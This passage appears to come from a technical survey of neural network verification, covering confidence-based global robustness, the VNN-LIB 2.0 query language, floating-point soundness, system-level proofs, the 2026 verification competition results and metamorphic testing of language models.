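They also describe a classifier with an extra label that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs pass if they get the same label or if either gets the extra one. Any chain of nearby images from a 6 to a 9 must then include an image with the extra label. However, a classifier that gives every input the extra label also satisfies the rule. Some networks of this kind come with a program that certifies individual answers. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier certifiers were unsound in certain circumstances, and wrote one whose code they proved correct.

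### Agreement only where the model is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, exempt inputs by the model's own confidence. Their rule is:

if x and x′ differ by at most ε, and the confidence at x is above κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

The confidence is the model's highest probability after softmax, a formula that turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that sum to 1:

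softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Rounding the inputs wouldn't remove the need for an exemption, because a series of one-unit steps still connects any two values. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses rounded inputs and keeps the confidence condition.

To check the property, Athavale and colleagues use Marabou, a solver that represents a network as equations with variables for each neuron. They duplicate every variable and equation, which gives two copies of the network with the same weights and separate inputs. They then add constraints that the two inputs are within ε of each other, the first copy is confident in its label, and the second copy returns a different label. They run a separate query for each label the first copy could return, and the property holds if none of the queries has a solution.

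Marabou accepts only formulas made of straight pieces, so softmax has to be approximated in two steps. The exact probability of label i depends on a smooth combination of all the rival scores. That combination is at least the highest rival score m, and at most m + ln(n − 1). The probability therefore lies between two values of the sigmoid function S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)):

S(zᵢ − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ S(zᵢ − m).

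The published lower bound adds ln(n − 1) instead of subtracting it, but the sign is correct in the error analysis. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top label's probability is 0.665, and the bounds are 0.576 and 0.731. The second step replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

The gap between the bounds can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two labels, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To prove the property for a confidence of 0.9 with three labels, the solver must check it at a confidence of about 0.73. With ten labels, the error would cover most of the confidence range. Athavale and colleagues say that their method is limited to between two and five labels.

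They trained networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets: German credit records, American census records labelled by whether income exceeds $50,000, the COMPAS records, and law students' bar exam results. They tried distances from 0.001 to 1 and confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They proved that the census, COMPAS and bar exam models were robust for confidence above 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per query. The credit model had violations at thresholds below 0.7 but none above 0.75.

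These proofs may reveal more about the models than about robustness. The census and bar exam models have two labels, so their confidence is never below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore exempts only exact ties, and the chain argument applies again, so a model that passes can make almost no use of any feature that varies continuously. The credit result has a similar weakness, because it holds even at large distances. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 covers all possible applicants, so either no applicant gets a confidence above the threshold or all of them get the same label. The accuracies fit this explanation. The credit model was right 71 per cent of the time on data in which 70 per cent of people are good risks, and the census model was right 77 per cent of the time on data in which about 76 per cent earn $50,000 or less.

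For the fairness properties, the two records must differ in a sensitive attribute and nearly match in everything else. Athavale and colleagues proved that neither gender nor age changes the credit model's label at confidence above 0.5, and each proof took about 11 seconds. For COMPAS, the solver found an example in which changing a person's ethnicity changed the label, even with the threshold at 0.99. Because of the softmax error, they ran the network on that example and found that its actual confidence was 0.969. After almost three hours, the solver proved that no such example exists above 0.999, which leaves open whether one exists between 0.969 and 0.999.

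### How far the proofs now reach

In the 2024 method, the solver has to work out for itself how the two copies are related. TwoSafe, a tool from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, also bounds the difference between the two copies at every neuron. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as:

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

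x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a difference of at most 0.1. With separate terms for x and x′, the calculated difference could be as large as 1.

When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem by dividing the range of a, b or c. The two halves then overlap enough to include every pair. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.53, because the two inputs would fall in different halves.

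TwoSafe also avoids the softmax formula. A label can have a probability above 0.9 only if its score exceeds every other label's score by more than ln 9, or about 2.2, so TwoSafe checks for that gap instead. With five labels, a label with a gap of 2.2 can have a probability as low as 0.69, so the proof covers more inputs than it needs to.

The same paper introduces a weaker rule, which counts a disagreement only if the model is confident in both answers. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident that a picture shows a dog and 60 per cent confident that a slightly altered copy shows a cat. With a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, this disagreement violates the 2024 rule but not the weaker one. The weaker rule suits a system that rejects doubtful answers or refers them to a person.

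The table gives some of TwoSafe's results, with a limit of two hours per property.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | κ | One answer confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved, 6,914 s |
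| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violation, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |

The 2024 method handled only the bar exam network. On the other networks, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false violations. The violation in the table also counts as a violation in the case where TwoSafe ran out of memory, since any pair that breaks the weaker rule also breaks the stricter one.

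The collision avoidance result is the least secure. It covers only a small part of the input space, with three of the five inputs confined to narrow ranges. Athavale and colleagues also checked whether each network reaches the required confidence on any input, and they found such an input for every network except this one. The rule may therefore hold only because it never applies. The activity recognition network is larger but took seconds to verify, perhaps partly because it was trained with a penalty that tends to make verification easier.

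The TwoSafe paper compares its method only with an earlier one from the same researchers. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* had already verified digit classifiers with up to 2,077 neurons in 2024, over all possible images of 784 pixels. Its tool, VHAGaR, also measures confidence by the lead of the top score, and searches for the smallest lead at which a transformation can't change the label. For a classifier with 550 neurons, that lead was 9 per cent of the largest possible for a black square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner, and about 80 per cent for a rotation of exactly 10 degrees. The most confident real digits reached only about 30 per cent, so the guarantee for rotation covers none of them.

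That comparison also shows that even a high softmax threshold can be too weak. The largest possible lead for this classifier was 38.6, and 80 per cent of that is about 31. After softmax, a lead of 31 gives a probability within one part in a trillion of 1, so a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 would be far too low for this rotation.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on how far a score can move, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. Its tool, SABRE, splits each problem into cases based on the difference between a neuron's values in the two copies of the network. SABRE and the simpler verifier it runs first together solved 319 of 817 problems. But for the image networks, "global" meant all pairs of images within 2 to 12 brightness levels of one starting image. Proofs that cover the whole input space are still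 limited to networks with a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, depending on the network's depth and the transformation.

### What the exemptions leave out

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes confidence-based robustness as tolerating failures only close to the decision boundary, which is true only if the model is confident everywhere else. If a model is unsure about every foggy photograph, confidence-based robustness lets its labels for those photographs change freely, even though fog is where a driver most needs a steady answer. Referring such cases to a person works only if someone has time to respond.

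A developer can also lower a classifier's confidence without changing any of its labels, by dividing all the final scores by ten. With two labels, this turns a lead of 5 (99.3 per cent confidence) into a lead of 0.5 (62 per cent). Almost any classifier could pass at a threshold of 0.9 after this change. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass merely because its confidence is low, and point to separate research on making confidence match accuracy.

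A confidently wrong model can also pass, because both confidence rules, like the same-label check, compare the model only with itself.

Finally, "all inputs" includes many that never occur. Most possible arrangements of 784 pixels look like noise. The 561 inputs for activity recognition are statistics calculated from a phone's motion sensors, so most combinations of values are impossible. A proof that covers them all is stronger than anyone needs and harder to obtain than one limited to realistic inputs, and a violation may involve an input that no phone could produce. The VHAGaR paper notes that limiting the property to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. Someone therefore has to judge, for each violation, whether the model could ever receive that input.

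## Writing properties as queries for a solver

A property is easier to limit to realistic inputs when each input is a named physical quantity. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the usual example. Its networks take five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. They score five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

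There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 neurons, and researchers have tested verifiers on the same ten properties since 2017. Each property limits the scores throughout a region of inputs, without using a reference input. The transformation T(x; c) is therefore c, the parameter space C is the region, and the checker uses only the output.

### One property in words, logic and code

Take the rule that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards one's own, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Let x₀ to x₄ be the inputs in the order above and y₀ to y₄ the scores, with y₀ for "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and ranges invented for this example, the rule in logic is:

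for all x, if 1,500 ≤ x₀ ≤ 2,000, −0.05 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.05, 3.10 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3.14, 900 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1,100 and 900 ≤ x₄ ≤ 1,100, then y₁ < y₀ or y₂ < y₀ or y₃ < y₀ or y₄ < y₀.

A solver searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The query therefore has to describe a violation, which is an input in the region for which y₀ is no higher than any other score. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the field's current query language, it looks like this after an opening line that gives the version:

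```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 1500.0) (<= X[0,0] 2000.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.05)  (<= X[0,1] 0.05)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 3.10)   (<= X[0,2] 3.14)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 900.0)  (<= X[0,3] 1100.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] 900.0)  (<= X[0,4] 1100.0)))

(assert (and (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
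             (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
```

The operator comes first, so `(<= A B)` means A ≤ B. Counting starts at 0, so `X[0,3]` is the fourth input. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns five input values that violate the property. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist and the property holds.

It is easy to forget to negate the property. If the last assertion stated the rule itself, "satisfiable" would mean only that the network follows the rule for at least one input in the region. VNN-LIB has no "not" and no "if … then", so whoever writes the query has to negate the property by hand, turning each "or" into "and" and each < into ≥. The query above counts a tie for the lowest score as a violation, and replacing `<=` with `<` in the last assertion would let ties pass.

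The region can also be wrong. Angles in these networks run from −π to π, so an aircraft whose heading is just past 180 degrees has a value of x₂ near −3.14. The query misses this aircraft, although it is flying towards us just as directly. Covering both sides requires either a disjunction or a second query.

### Translating the checkers

The checkers for classifiers and steering models become short conditions of the same kind. For the traffic sign classifier, `Y[0,0]`, `Y[0,1]` and `Y[0,2]` are the scores for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The original photograph's top two labels were "stop" and "yield". For the steering model, the original output was 0.18 and the tolerance is 0.1.

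| Checker | What a violation is | Condition in the query |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged top label | another label scores at least as high as "stop" | `(or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0]))` |
| Top-2 safety | "speed limit" scores at least as high as both others | `(and (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,1]))` |
| Tolerance safety | the output is below 0.08 or above 0.28 | `(or (< Y[0,0] 0.08) (> Y[0,0] 0.28))` |

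With more labels, top-k safety is violated if any label outside the original top k scores at least as high as all k of them. Checking this for n labels takes k(n − k) comparisons, so a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 999 for top-1 safety and 4,975 for top-5 safety.

All these conditions are linear, meaning they only add variables and multiply them by constants. IoU isn't linear, but VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it because the language includes multiplication, and an author can remove the division by multiplying both sides by the denominator. However, a solver may not support such a query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way for a tool to report which features it supports, so that its developers can adopt the new version without supporting all of it.

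### Why a rotation doesn't fit

VNN-LIB 2.0 has addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, but no sine or cosine, so an author can't write the formula for where a rotated pixel comes from. A query's only variables are the inputs, outputs and intermediate values of networks, so the angle can't be a variable unless a network takes it as an input.

One solution is to put the transformation inside the network. Extra layers at the front take the angle and produce the rotated photograph, so the only input the query has to limit is the angle. This works only if the solver can handle the operations in those layers. The annual verification competition has a similar benchmark for power grids, in which a network predicts how to run a grid and further layers calculate how far the prediction violates the laws of alternating current. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers put the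 sines and cosines in the network because the query language lacks them. Another benchmark uses a trained network to produce slanted copies of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the slants that this network produces.

The alternative is to calculate bounds on each pixel beforehand and write them into the query as constants. MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, does this for camera movements. These constant bounds are looser than DeepG's sloping lines. The movements are also tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

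### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The first version of VNN-LIB was little more than a list of assertions about variables called X0, X1, Y0 and so on. Roy and colleagues identify four faults. The language had no formal grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible versions of it. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It had no number types, so a query's author couldn't specify whether the solver should use exact or rounded arithmetic. It also had no semantics to define the mathematical problem that a query represents, so nobody could prove that a solver was solving the right problem.

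Researchers worked around the second fault by altering the networks. To compare two runs, they merged two copies of a network into one file. The solver then couldn't reuse what it had derived about one copy for the other, and it verified a different file from the one in use. For a benchmark about a taxiing aircraft, the designers added connections that carried the inputs through to the output, so that a query could compare the output with a formula in the inputs.

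With version 2.0, published in May 2026, authors can declare several networks. For a lender's network that takes only income and debt, the rule that a higher income must never raise the predicted risk becomes this query, leaving out the ranges:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output R float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B float32 [1,2])
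  (declare-output S float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= A[0,0] B[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] B[0,1]))
(assert (> S[0,0] R[0,0]))
```

The second applicant earns at least as much as the first and has the same debt, but gets a higher risk. The line `(equal-to f)` specifies that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the solver can share bounds between the copies. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

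A query can also refer to values inside a network. This would suit the Audi network for which Cheng and colleagues defined "the road bends to the right" by a test on neurons near the output. The new version checks number types strictly, so a query can't add a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one, even though a computer could do so safely.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge one gap in the semantics. Nearly all verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for part of the format since 2024, but had announced no release date by 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore leaves the meaning of a network to be defined later. It lists what any model format must define and bases its own definitions on that list.

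Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs. Agda rules out contradictions and ambiguities between the grammar, the types and the semantics. It doesn't establish what a given ONNX file computes or whether any solver follows the standard.

### When a proof over real numbers fails

The rounding in floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof even when nobody has built the network to exploit it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give a small example. SoftSign is a function that some networks apply to the output of each neuron:

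SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

Over the real numbers, SoftSign always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it sometimes decreases:

| Step | x = 15 | x = 15.00000286 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value of 1 + x | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| Value after rounding | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| Exact SoftSign | 0.93750000 | 0.93750001 |
| 32-bit SoftSign | 0.93750000 | 0.93749994 |

Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer has to round 1 + x, in this case upwards. Dividing by the rounded number gives a result that is slightly too small. A correct proof that the SoftSign formula never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program. In an ACAS Xu network, errors of this size can change which score is lowest when two scores are nearly equal.

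A safer approach is to prove a stronger property, which could require some other score to be at least 0.001 lower than y₀ rather than just lower. The original property then holds for the program too, provided that rounding never changes the difference between two scores by 0.001 or more. Someone still has to prove that limit on rounding for the software and hardware in use.

VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption visible but doesn't solve this problem. If the author declares every number as `real`, the solver may use exact arithmetic, and the author accepts that the result may not hold for the running program. If the author writes `float32`, the solver must answer for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues chose this compromise because many existing solvers work only with real numbers, and excluding them would have been just as undesirable.

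Another option is to verify the program's code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. For the simplest programs, the researchers found the correct verdicts by trying every 32-bit input. Of 58 basic properties of functions such as the exponential and the square root, 16 failed.

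### From a network to a whole system

An ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, so it doesn't establish that two aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how they move afterwards. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof about a whole system into two parts. A solver proves that the network has some property ψ, and a person uses a proof assistant to prove that the system is safe with any controller that has ψ. Together, these proofs imply that the system is safe with this network.

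Their main example is a car in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The network takes the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns u, the change in the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is:

if s and s′ are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then |u + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

These numbers look arbitrary, but they follow from how the car moves. Each new position is the old position plus the velocity plus the wind speed. If w′ and w″ are the wind speeds at this step and the next, and e and e′ are the errors in the two readings, the position at the next step works out as:

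p″ = (u + 2s′ − s) + (w″ − w′) − 2e′ + e.

The first part is less than 1.25 in size, and the other three are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the car is less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then less than 3.25 from the centre, so ψ applies again at the following step. Repeating this argument proves that the car always stays less than 3 units from the centre, however long it drives and however strong the wind eventually becomes. Closed-loop verification, by contrast, usually covers a fixed period, such as the 11.9 seconds of the braking tests.

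ψ is written in Vehicle, a language with "for all" and "if … then". The Vehicle compiler turns ψ into queries for the solver Marabou, so nobody has to negate it by hand. The compiler can also turn ψ into a training objective for the network and into definitions for four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues completed the car proof in all four. In Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time in a continuous-time model.

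Vehicle records the solver's result with a fingerprint of the model file, so the proof assistant never examines the network. Earlier attempts to put trained networks inside proof assistants supported only three kinds of operation and had difficulty with large networks. Agda and Rocq can check Vehicle's record to detect whether someone has replaced the file, but this doesn't yet work for the other two proof assistants. Users also have to trust the solver and the Vehicle compiler. Vehicle's numbers are real numbers, so the rounding problem remains.

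### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 verification competition, while Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven in 2025. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, with 3,373 cases that each pair one network with one query. The table gives results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Kaulen entered for comparison.

| Tool | Solved | Property holds | Property violated | Wrong or unsupported |
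|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck was new, and two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second without a single wrong result in the regular track.

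ACAS Xu has become easy for the best tools. Ladner and colleagues note that the original proofs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. The properties held in 139 cases, and the tools found a violation in the other 47.

The 94 per cent figure is flattering because nearly a third of the cases come from safeNLP, which uses two networks of about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP cases and 91 per cent of the rest. The next table shows how much the benchmarks vary, with the share that α,β-CROWN solved in the last column.

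| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | What may vary | What must hold | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | positions and speeds | limits on the advisory scores | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | same label | 100% |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | inputs to database and video-streaming software | small error, or a larger output for a larger input | 100% |
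| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | electricity demand | physical limits nearly met | 99% |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | camera position or angle | same label | 99% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | one pixel to all 150,528 | same label | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | every pixel, by 1 to 15 levels | same label | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | every pixel, by 1 level | same label | 62% |

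A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool proved every case for VGG-16 but struggled with transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose operations are harder to bound. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases safe, so the 80 per cent that were solved are all violations.

Several benchmarks also exclude cases that were too easy, so these shares don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary network.

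### Wrong verdicts

The count of wrong results includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not every wrong result is a false proof. An experimental tool called Agate had 955 wrong results, but its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT had 94 and lost all its points on two benchmarks as a result. α,β-CROWN's only wrong result was on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid violations where standard searches rarely find them.

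On other benchmarks, a false proof can go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody has produced a counterexample. But the designers had removed most cases with known violations, and a faulty tool that always output "holds" would have scored just as well. ACT also had ten wrong results on other benchmarks, so this result needs independent confirmation. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

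Rounding also caused disputes. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the query's conditions by a small amount and still count, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample couldn't count against a tool that had reported that the property held.

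### Beyond small pixel changes

Eight of the 24 regular benchmarks, containing 29 per cent of the cases, mainly test small pixel changes to pictures. Most of the others limit physical quantities, sentence representations or the inputs of a controller. The cersyve group covers a controller's entire range of states instead of a region around one example, although its networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs. None of the regular benchmarks described in the competition report involves rotating a photograph by a few degrees.

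The new features of VNN-LIB 2.0 have had little use so far. Every regular benchmark came in both versions of the language, and only four benchmarks in the smaller extended track, with 200 cases, required version 2.0. Two of these apply multi-run properties to ACAS Xu networks. In the monotonicity benchmark, four tools found a violation in all 50 cases. In the benchmark on pairs of networks with the same structure, α,β-CROWN proved 46 cases and found violations in the other 4, while only three other tools solved any.

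## Language models: text outputs and fallible checkers

A solver query must be written as limits on numbers, so the safeNLP benchmark turns each sentence into 30 numbers. However, no known limits on these numbers include every paraphrase of a sentence and exclude everything else. A property such as "the answer must stay the same when the question is reworded" is therefore easy to state in words but hard to write as a solver query.

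Safety properties are hard to test on language models. A question has too many paraphrases to list, unlike the rotations of a photograph, which VeriVis could list. Most language models also choose each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Zheng and colleagues note that some variation can remain even at settings that always choose the likeliest word. Someone also has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and two different answers may both be right. When there are thousands of answers, the judge is usually another model, which also makes mistakes.

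### Relations that keep the answer and relations that change it

Testers often write properties of language models as metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

The output relation R_out must hold whenever the input relation R_in holds. In Pei and colleagues' scheme, the transformation produces inputs that satisfy R_in, and the checker tests whether R_out holds.

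The simplest relations require the answer to stay the same. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂). Cho and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered "neither" for the original sentences, but answered "follows" for a paraphrase.

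Other relations require the answer to change. Suppose a model reads a passage and states how one person in it is related to another. If it answers "parent" for Anna and Ben, it should answer "child" for Ben and Anna. Parenthood is asymmetric, so swapping the two people must reverse the answer, just as mirroring a road image must reverse the steering angle. A checker that requires the same answer would fail a model that gets both questions right. Marriage is symmetric, so swapping two spouses must leave the answer unchanged.

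### What 560,000 tests found

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language, and collected 191 relations from them. They built 36 of these into a tool called LLMORPH and used it to test GPT-4 (November 2023 version), LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two things. LLMORPH ran about 560,000 tests, each comparing the model's answers to an original text and to at least one altered version.

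On average, 18 per cent of the tests reported a violation. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for LLaMA 3 and 21 per cent for Hermes 2. The rate varied much more between relations than between models, as this selection shows.

| Change to the input | Required output | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties to an asymmetric relation | the reverse relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | a different answer | 39% |
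| Replace words with their opposites | a different answer | 27% |
| Replace characters at random | the same answer | 23% |
| Paraphrase | the same answer | 17% |
| Add spaces | the same answer | 12% |
| Add an unrelated sentence at the end | the same answer | 11% |
| Given that A implies B and B implies C, compare A with C | anything but "contradicts" | under 1% |

A low violation rate may only mean that the relation is easy to satisfy. The relation in the last row accepts two of the three possible answers, so a model can make many mistakes without violating it.

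The 80 per cent figure may be too low. The paper also divides the tests by whether the original answer matched the dataset's label, and in that breakdown 95 per cent of the tests of asymmetric relations are violations. For symmetric relations, the lower figure is 6 per cent and the breakdown gives 49 per cent. This could be because the lower figures are percentages of all pairs, including those to which the relation doesn't apply. Asymmetric relations would then make up 80/95 of the pairs, or 84 per cent, and symmetric ones 6/49, or 12 per cent. Together these cover nearly all the pairs, as expected.

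Comparing the results with the labels also shows that metamorphic testing missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. About 53 per cent of the tests passed both the label check and the metamorphic check, and about 10 per cent failed both. In another 27 per cent, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the altered text.

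In the remaining 11 per cent, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Cho and colleagues count these as faults that checking against labels would have missed, but some must be false alarms, because the test can fail even when the model has made no error.

### How false alarms arise

To estimate the share of false alarms, Cho and colleagues randomly sampled three violations for each combination of model, task and relation and checked them by hand. They give the total as 937 in their introduction but 967 in the section on this check. About 62 per cent were real faults. In *LLMORPH* (2025), a paper about the tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and the task.

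The most common cause was the transformation. LLMORPH makes simple changes, such as adding spaces, with ordinary code, but uses Hermes 2 for paraphrases and other complex changes. Either method can alter the meaning. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, and failing to answer that is probably not the model's fault. A transformation can also change too little. If the tool removes a keyword but the passage still contains the answer, a model that correctly keeps its answer fails the test. Occlusion raised the same problem for image classifiers, but for text it can't be fixed by limiting an angle or the size of a mask.

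The checker also causes false alarms. When answers are free text, LLMORPH uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are. Answers count as the same if they score at least 0.8 and as different if they score at most 0.4. Two answers that score 0.6 are neither, so they fail whether the relation requires the same answer or a different one. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms arose because "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning scored too low to count as the same. In the task on relations, 24 per cent arose because several answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

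The checker also misses real faults. Cho and colleagues chose the two thresholds to keep 75 per cent of the real violations in a preliminary sample. Stricter tests would have kept more but raised more false alarms.

False alarms should be subtracted relation by relation, before averaging. Multiplying 18 per cent by 62 per cent would give the share of tests that found a real fault, about 11 per cent, if the hand-checked sample had the same mix of relations as the reported violations, but the sample gave each combination equal weight. Suppose one relation reports violations in 40 per cent of tests, of which 30 per cent are real, and another reports them in 10 per cent, of which 94 per cent are real. The averages are 25 and 62 per cent, which multiply to 15.5 per cent. The rates of real faults are 12 and 9.4 per cent, which average 10.7 per cent.

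Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests that developers run the same tests each time the model or its prompt changes, and investigate if the failure rate rises. The share of false alarms matters less here because many of them will recur in every run, so a rise in the failure rate is more informative than the rate itself.

### Do the failures repeat?

When a model's words are sampled at random, a single failure could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times with the same texts. Of these, 28 per cent failed all ten times, 62 per cent failed at least six times, and 8 per cent never failed again.

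Repeating a test shows whether a failure is stable or occasional, but not whether it is a real fault or a false alarm. Among the hand-checked cases, 21 per cent of the real faults and 23 per cent of the false alarms failed every time. False alarms from bad transformations were the most persistent, with 46 per cent failing every time, because the faulty text was the same in every run.

Randomness in a model's answers also changes what it means for the model to be locally safe. If a model answers a paraphrase correctly 95 per cent of the time, one run will probably pass, but a hundred runs will almost certainly include a violation. The specification therefore has to set a minimum probability that the model's output passes the checker.

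### Results from 2026

All three models in the LLMORPH study are old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Newer studies cover different tasks, and none repeats LLMORPH's tests on the leading models.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models, with 66 million to 500 million parameters, each trained for a single task. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, sort news stories by topic, and sort reports about software into bugs, requests and questions. For each text, the researchers estimated which word influenced the model's answer most, then deleted or replaced it. Some models relied on superficial clues. One changed the topic it assigned to a story about European shares when the researchers removed the name of the news agency AFP from the headline.

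The study is most useful for showing how much invalid tests can exaggerate a model's fragility. Deleting the most influential word changed the label that DistilBERT, the smallest model, gave to 17.57 per cent of film reviews. After an automatic check discarded altered reviews whose meaning had changed or whose wording was unnatural, the figure fell to 1.71 per cent, about a tenth of the original.

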